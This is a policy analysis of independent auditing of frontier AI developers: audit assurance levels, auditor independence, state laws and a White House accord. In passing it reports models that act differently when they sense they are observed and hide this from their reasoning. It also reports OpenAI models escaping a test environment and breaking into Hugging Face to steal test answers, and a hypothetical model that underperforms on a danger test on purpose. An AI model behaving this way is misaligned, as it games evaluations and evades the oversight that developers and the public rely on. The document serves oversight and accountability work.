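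| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, computing records, staff in several departments | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of good results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision, including training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
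| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and samples of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion and flaws in cryptography that nobody knows about |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which could be defined as companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. It describes AAL-1 as achievable as of January 2026 and forecasts that AAL-2 will be achievable by mid-2026. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control and could one day help the US and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

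A developer with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford the first two levels. Auditing seven releases a year at AAL-1 would cost $2.1 million to $4.2 million at the paper's estimates. For a developer with $20 million in revenue, a single AAL-1 audit would cost 1.5% to 3% of that revenue. The paper is mainly about models that developers keep on their own servers, and it applies only part of its scheme to models that anyone can download.

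### A danger threshold at each level

The levels are easier to compare when applied to a single claim, for example, that Alder scored 43% on a biological-risk test and is therefore below the 80% danger threshold.

At AAL-1, an auditor might spend three weeks putting its own private questions to Alder, with the safeguards on and off. If Alder scored about 45%, the auditor could report finding no evidence that the model comes close to the threshold. But the auditor would largely rely on the developer's word that the tested model is the released one. It could therefore test the older version, as the developer did, and miss the two weeks of extra training.

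An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the developer's own tests and confirm that the model under audit is the one customers use. That should catch the version error, and the auditor might also find the extra training in the computing records. The auditor would still assume that the samples were representative and that nobody was trying to deceive. If managers kept a more dangerous variant for a few customers and left it off the list of models, an AAL-2 auditor could miss it.

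At AAL-3, the auditor would see every major training run as it happened and would know about the extra two weeks without asking. At AAL-4, the auditor could use the computing hardware to confirm which models had run on it, without relying on the developer's honesty.

Reliably catching the error that mattered most for Alder therefore requires at least AAL-2, because an audit at the minimum level would catch it only by luck. No level of audit determines whether 80% is a sensible threshold. The paper proposes that auditors apply standards set in advance, but it acknowledges that no accepted set of criteria is detailed enough for frontier AI. Existing rules mostly require a developer to have a safety policy but specify little of what it should contain.

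### Who pays the auditor

Most proposals would let developers choose and pay their auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the FRONTIER Act mainly for this reason. Under the Act, developers would hire auditors from a list of licensed "independent verification organizations". These organizations would compete for clients, and lenient ones might win more.

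The market for outside evaluations is small and closely connected. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at ICML in 2026, traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the people who ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside groups appeared in the cards of several developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. AVERI's own funders include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage said these employees "would love to see more accountability".

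*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several safeguards for auditors' independence. Payment should never depend on the findings, lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between developers and auditors should wait before working on audits that involve their former employer. No client should provide a large share of an auditor's income; the limit in other fields is often 10% or 15%.

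This last rule would be difficult to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. The Future of Life Institute grades nine. An auditor that worked for all nine, charged them equally and had no other clients would get about 11% of its income from each. If three such auditors split the nine equally, each would get a third of its income from each client. Auditors could add clients outside frontier AI, but selling other services to the same developers would create the same conflict of interest that Rice and Weber linked to unreported weaknesses.

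The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer's risk would lose money, so it would want an honest audit. This works best for losses that an insurer can pay. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $1 billion one, so the insurer has little reason to pay for work that would prevent the additional damage. Brundage et al. also favor research into having insurers pay for audits, but they expect insurance to be more useful for the everyday risks of AI products than for the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

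A levy on all developers could avoid both problems if a regulator chose the auditors and paid them from the proceeds. The paper lists this among several options without recommending one, and its requirement that someone other than the developer pay applies only at AAL-3 and above. A simpler partial remedy is to let a regulator veto the developer's choice of auditor, as the FTC could with Facebook's choice of privacy assessor in 2020.

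### Skills and methods

Only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI when *Frontier AI Auditing* came out. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because a role missing from the audit team "can't be audited" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

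The paper proposes building audit teams from several organizations. For example, a large accounting firm might manage the audit while a biosecurity group tests the model and a security firm tries to break into the servers. One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit. An accreditation program would set a basic standard, with additional qualifications for specialists, and university researchers could work on audits part-time. Recent employees of a developer could contribute to narrow technical questions but not lead audits.

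These measures should make AAL-1 and AAL-2 possible for most frontier developers. They would help less with audits that need the rarest skills, because the people best able to judge a virology test may already work for a developer or own its shares.

Auditing methods can also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier tests treated a model like a chatbot and asked it questions. Such a test reveals little about a model that works for hours with other software. According to Krywko, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that models behave differently depending on who they think the user is. With people from AI companies, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that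 they have recognized someone.

Chiodo concludes that auditors must sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and an auditor would need tests before release as well as samples from actual use.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends keeping the goals of an audit fixed while letting auditors change their methods. It also recommends that findings expire when the facts behind them change. An auditor might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, look again whenever there is a release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. According to the paper, there is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a finding.

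### Secrets and access to staff

Developers have good reasons to protect model weights, customers' data and details of weapons tests. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft of the federal bill.

In other industries, companies considering an acquisition already use a separate "clean team", which can read the target's confidential files but takes no part in commercial decisions. AI auditors could work under similar restrictions, using monitored computers at the developer's offices, and different auditors could see different parts of the system. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps the developer's model secret from the evaluator and the evaluator's test secret from the developer, but so far only on small systems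 that customers do not use.

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish their findings. This would give them access to people, but Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards both warned that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticize those colleagues. Rotating the evaluators, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for audit partners, would reduce this risk but lose some of their knowledge.

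Amodei would also let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the published findings, but not a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". One way to limit abuse is to let the auditor see the full version and comment on the cuts. METR has done this with one Anthropic safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

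### What readers may take from a clean opinion

Even an honest audit can mislead if readers think it covered more than it did. Investors often believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance. The AALs are meant to prevent this misunderstanding, and the paper recommends that each report state its AAL, its scope and what the auditor could not examine.

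Calling the lowest level, AAL-1, an audit may mislead customers. A customer who reads that an AI model has "passed an independent audit" may not look up what AAL-1 means. The paper acknowledges that an AAL-1 engagement relies so heavily on what the company says that it would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. In financial reporting, limited assurance usually comes from a "review". Using that term for AAL-1 would be more accurate and have no downside.

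The danger is greater if a clean audit opinion also protects the developer in court. The paper warns that giving broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

Outside checks make models safer only if somebody responds to the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that developers had responded to such evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation groups published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

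The researchers kept 211 findings that were unfavorable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific public response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The response had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding.

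Of the 179 findings, 154 (86%) received no such response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of findings that had no documented response. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the people who found it. SecureBio's report describes how OpenAI replaced the GPT-6.2 Astra variant that rarely refused requests, but the Belfer study counts only responses that the company itself documents. When outside testers work with a developer before release, the developer may also fix problems that then never appear in a report as open findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites government testers in the US and Britain whose discoveries led developers to make changes before release.

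The study shows that the public usually can't tell whether a developer fixed a serious problem. Casper's team recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing them and checking the fixes, as in industries such as food, drugs and transportation. Sarbanes-Oxley has a partial version of this, because managers cannot call their controls effective until they have fixed every material weakness. AI auditors could require developers to reply in writing to every serious finding, including any they reject, and could report at the next audit whether the developers did what they had promised.

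### Checking controls and repeating tests

An outsider can check a safety claim by examining how the developer produced it or by testing the model again, and the two methods catch different errors. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a writer from Fathom, the nonprofit behind several of the licensing proposals, calls for an "independent crash test" of AI products rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act instead describes a compliance audit.

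| Problem with Alder | Audit of the controls | Repeat of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict grading turned 47% into 43% | Found by regrading the answers | Probably missed |
| The released version scores 81% | Found by comparing fingerprints | Found if the auditor tests the version on sale |
| Staff left out runs with high scores | Found from the log and computing bills | Missed unless the new runs also score high |
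| Managers raised the threshold after seeing the score | Found from the dated rule | Missed |
| Poor settings held the score down | Missed if a specialist approved them | Found if the auditor's settings are better |
| The questions do not measure the danger | Usually missed | Found only with a different test |
| Alder recognized the test and did badly on purpose | Missed | Often missed |

The result in the first row depends on chance. If the developer and the auditor each choose 200 questions at random, two accurately reported scores of around 45% can differ by almost ten points. A new test therefore can't detect a four-point error in the developer's original score, but regrading the original answers can. A new test would easily reveal the difference between 43% and 81%, even if all the developer's records were false.

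Control audits can also cover more claims, because an auditor can check the process behind hundreds of scores by tracing a sample to the logs. Repeating a test provides evidence about only that test and that version of the model. Evidence about controls remains useful for the next release if the developer keeps the same procedures.

Current practice favors testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks. A review of methods examines their design but doesn't show that staff followed them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry group of frontier developers, describes outside assessments that confirm a developer's results, use independent methods or add expertise. It recommends these assessments "where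 appropriate", which leaves developers considerable freedom to decide when that is.

In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor would use both methods, repeating some of the developer's tests and inspecting release checklists, decision records and logs. With limited time, the auditor could check the controls behind all the scores and repeat only the tests where an error might change a decision. A danger test that a model passed by five points would be better to repeat than the one Alder passed by 37, unless the auditor had reason to doubt which version of Alder was tested.

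## State laws on false safety statements and independent audits

Most proposals for AI auditors have not been adopted, but three US states have written parts of them into law. California has banned materially false statements about catastrophic AI risks since January 2026. New York's ban takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A small open-weight developer with $20 million in revenue, like the one in the section on costs, would be exempt from nearly all of these duties.

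### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's danger thresholds, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of model weights. The state does not set or approve the thresholds. A developer may change its framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

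The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement, which makes that part of the card a legal disclosure.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

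SB 53 bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about this risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their framework. The ban would cover the claim that the invented model Alder was below its biological danger threshold. It would probably not cover the hallucination rate that OpenAI changed twice after launching GPT-6 Astra. The law does not define "materially", so a court would have to decide whether reporting Alder's score as 43% instead of 47% violates it.

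### Honest mistakes

SB 53's ban on false safety statements exempts a developer's good-faith statement if it was "reasonable under the circumstances". The reasonableness condition makes internal controls legally useful, even though the law doesn't require any particular control.

In the more serious Alder error, the developer unknowingly released a version it had not tested, because its only check was an engineer's signature. The developer believed its claim, so it acted in good faith. But the attorney general could argue that one signature was not a reasonable basis for a claim about biological weapons. A developer that used software to compare the tested and released versions would have a better defense if that software failed.

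SB 53 does not explicitly require AI developers to correct a release report that later turns out to be wrong. Public companies, by contrast, restate their accounts when they discover errors in them. A developer that kept repeating a claim after learning it was false would presumably lose the good-faith defense, but the law sets no deadline for a correction.

One objection in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong is that the ban will discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, where a company can avoid the subject. Companies must still address it in their release reports, but they could do so more vaguely.

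Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The final law also omits rules for auditors and a requirement that developers keep audit reports for five years, both of which were still in an August 2025 draft, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025).

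### Fines and whistleblowers

Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes. In the earlier cost example, delaying a release cost such a developer about $19 million a week, so the maximum fine for one violation would be less than the cost of a nine-hour delay to fix a claim. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so one false score repeated in three documents might count as one violation or three.

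SB 53's penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers. The law prohibits smaller companies that train frontier models from lying about catastrophic risk, but sets no fine for doing so. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

Whistleblowers may matter more than fines. SB 53 protects employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Employers may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

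Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. They don't have to share them with a director or officer who is accused.

Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the special protection, which leaves out people who may know a lot about a system card's accuracy. For example, Anthropic's contractors rate its models' answers, and an outside company built the cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly online.

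### What New York changes

New York's governor signed amendments to the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that the law firm sees the amended act as closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same ban on false statements and good-faith exception as California's law.

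New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" each one. More detail gives the attorney general more promises to compare with what the company did. New York also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, while California allows 15 days from discovery.

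New York will create an office for AI developers in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and developers will pay for it. The office can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, so it might be able to make developers report on their internal controls without a new law. Compulsory audits would be harder to justify under the same power, since an audit is more than a report.

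The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first. The amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labor law for protection.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its law, SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

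The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10. That section requires developers to follow a framework and publish release reports, and it bans materially false statements. Read literally, the act requires the auditor to consider whether the catastrophic-risk claims in a system card are false or misleading, as well as whether staff followed the company's procedures. Auditors may prefer a narrower reading, because their report only has to describe whether the developer "has substantially complied".

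The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee must not depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the act does not require it to rotate auditors or prohibit it from buying other services from its auditor.

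Audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Existing standards can guide how an auditor gathers evidence, but they don't define which virology score is dangerous. The auditor has to use the developer's own framework to decide that, much as PwC used Facebook's own framework to assess its privacy program.

The developer must give the auditor all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to show later what an opinion was based on. The act also doesn't require developers to keep test logs, which is a bigger weakness because the auditor may have no record of the tests to check.

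The auditor's report must explain any material deviations from the law, describe the methods and conflicts of interest, and give a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general may also ask for the report, but the developer can redact that copy too. Another clause makes any unredacted copies held by the state confidential, which suggests that legislators expected the state to obtain some.

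The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029. By then most of the models covered could be out of date.

### Comparison with Sarbanes-Oxley

| Part of Sarbanes-Oxley | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives certify the report | Missing | Missing | Missing, though the lead auditor signs the audit |
| Management keeps controls and assesses them yearly | Partial: must describe and follow its governance practices | Partial: same duty, with more detail | Partial: same as California, from 2028 |
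| Someone tests the controls | Missing | Missing | Partial: auditor assesses them, but the act prescribes no tests |
| Outsider gives an opinion | Missing: developer only discloses outside evaluators' role | Missing: same as California | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Public body oversees the auditors | Missing from SB 53 | Missing | Missing |
| Sanctions | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Same as New York |

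None of the three state AI laws makes a named executive answerable for a safety claim. They fine the company, whereas a chief executive can go to prison under Sarbanes-Oxley.

California has separately begun to regulate AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two further California measures from 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for AI auditors, and AB 1405 creates a registry and bars unregistered auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that helped with some of these measures. For now, Illinois requires audits but does not check the auditors, and California will register auditors even though SB 53 does not require anyone to hire one.

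### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its risk thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out. The model succeeded in 80% of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for the previous Codex model.

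A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that this rating should have triggered safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had clarified this in the system card. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed.

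The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security company Irregular also tested the model on long, multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. A model can improve without reaching the level that requires safeguards, and OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that level.

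Under SB 53, this could be two separate violations. The first is failing to comply with the framework, for which the law has no good-faith exception. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have violated the law even if it had honestly misunderstood its own document. The second is making a misleading statement about compliance. OpenAI could win on that claim even if its reading was wrong, as long as its statement was honest and reasonable.

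A dated record would help with the second issue. If OpenAI's staff had written down the "in conjunction with" reading months before the release, it would be easier to believe they had meant it all along. If it first appeared in the system card, critics could suspect that OpenAI chose it to fit the release. An auditor with access to internal documents could find out which happened, but readers of the system card can't.

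Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said OpenAI's wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Even if it is ambiguous, OpenAI wrote it, and courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Courts must read SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which might support interpreting unclear frameworks against developers in a similar way. Otherwise, a vague framework would protect a developer better than a precise one. Developers could respond by promising less, since SB 53 lets them choose their own commitments. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires little more of developers than to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

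OpenAI's defense became harder to apply to later models. In July 2026 it disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston's argument that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards should now apply.

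Critics also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. The wording again left room for doubt. The threshold refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough to meet it. OpenAI did not answer questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

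### Enforcement so far

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 yet. In February 2026, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. That month Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

The Hugging Face breach led to more visible action. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for the Astra models, including one on loss of control, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s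 AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). It is easier to prove that a company failed to publish a document than that it published a misleading statement, provided that the company clearly promised to publish the document.

In mid-November California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than SB 53 and is not subject to that law's $1 million limit, so the case could matter more to OpenAI than an SB 53 fine.

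The breach also exposed a limit in the incident reporting rules. When a model escapes control, the three state laws generally require a report only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. Developers must also report an incident that injures nobody if the model deceived them to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a serious break-in met none of these conditions.

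*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, is named after the approach behind SB 53. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the claims. The report calls the law a critical first step, and argues that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It also says that the early choice of how detailed frameworks should be will shape the system for years.

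So far, California has limited power to verify what AI companies report. Under SB 53, officials receive incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but they have no routine right to inspect test logs. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, as with the September subpoena, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since taken jobs at AI companies or in state government, including at Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

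### The federal bill and the EU's model reports

The FRONTIER Act would extend yearly independent audits nationwide. Unlike the Illinois law, it would allow developers to use only licensed auditors. Critics object that developers would hire their own auditors, an objection that also applies to the Illinois law.

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supported parts of the bill. The bill went to House committees in July and must pass both the House and the Senate to become law.

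An audit required by federal law could also replace the Illinois one. Illinois will let developers comply with its act by following a federal law that state officials have designated as equivalent, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. California and New York offer a similar option only for incident reports.

The European Union relies more on confidential reporting. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a model report before they release a model that could pose systemic risks. The report covers the developer's risk assessment, test results and safeguards. Regulators can therefore learn more than a system card reveals, but the public may see only a summary. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer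 can't find a qualified evaluator.

Signing the code is voluntary, but Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act has required frontier developers to adopt a safety policy since August 2025. Fines for violating the act's rules for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, 600 times California's limit for a single violation.

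## The White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to keep internal controls over their most capable models and have outsiders assess them. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord borrows much of its vocabulary from financial auditing, but it covers how models behave rather than what companies publish about them.

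### The text and who signed it

Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which SpaceX owns. The accord covers five of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute grades. The other four are the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French developer Mistral.

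Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
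2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside assessment.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

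The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense. The accord's wording on hacking follows a series of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models got out of their test environments.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

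The task force and the six companies met on December 3 and agreed on dates. The White House published the commitments that evening, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
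| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because of the order of the other deadlines, the first board review will probably rely on management's own account. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that even its most basic kind of audit takes weeks to a few months, so an auditor hired at the end of December would have little to tell the directors a month later. The standards may be only days old by then, and nobody can test whether a control works until it has run for a while.

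An auditor hired before the standards exist can warn the company if a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later have to judge its own work.

### Comparison with Sarbanes-Oxley

| Part of Sarbanes-Oxley | Equivalent in the accord |
|---|---|
| Management keeps internal controls | Yes, over models' capabilities and behavior |
| Management assesses the controls every year and publishes its conclusion | Partial: an internal team checks them, with no set schedule and no duty to publish |
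| Two named executives certify each report | None |
| An outside auditor publishes an opinion | Partial: an outsider assesses the controls, with no duty to publish |
| Management and the auditor use the same recognized criteria | None yet: the companies will develop standards together |
| Auditors need a license and must meet detailed independence rules | Only the word "independent" |
| Independent directors oversee the audit | Yes, but the accord does not make them choose the auditor |
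| A public body inspects the auditors | None |
| False certification is a crime | None |

By signing the accord, each of the six executives promised that their company would have controls, whereas a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate states that the controls exist and that the signer has evaluated them. If one of the six companies turns out to have had no working controls in 2027, its executive will have broken a promise but will not have signed a false report.

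The phrase "operating as intended" also makes the outside assessment narrower than an audit under Section 404(b), which covers the design of controls as well as their operation. Suppose a company intends its software to check 1% of conversations about viruses for signs of misuse. If the software checks 1%, it is operating as intended, even if most dangerous conversations go unchecked. PwC gave Facebook's privacy program a clean opinion on much the same basis. The first layer calls for "robust" controls, so an auditor could ask whether 1% is enough, but the accord contains no criteria for deciding.

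According to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Yet a company could meet all four without publishing any findings. The public might learn only that the company had hired a well-known firm, and some customers would take that to mean the findings were good.

### Dangerous models and inaccurate cards

None of the four layers mentions system cards. They bear on a card's accuracy only where the same failure affects both the model and its description. A hypothetical model, Alder, can illustrate this.

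Alder's developer released a more dangerous version than the one it had tested. The accord would cover this failure because it requires the company to monitor capabilities in deployment as well as in training. An outside evaluator would have good reason to ask when anyone last tested the deployed version.

A developer could instead run every test properly, tell its board about every result, and leave the highest-scoring runs out of the card. The auditor could then report no problem, because the controls over the model worked, even though the card misled readers. Something similar can happen by accident, as when Anthropic overstated how much of its monitoring system its testers had attacked. An auditor under the accord might have studied that test closely without comparing it with the published description.

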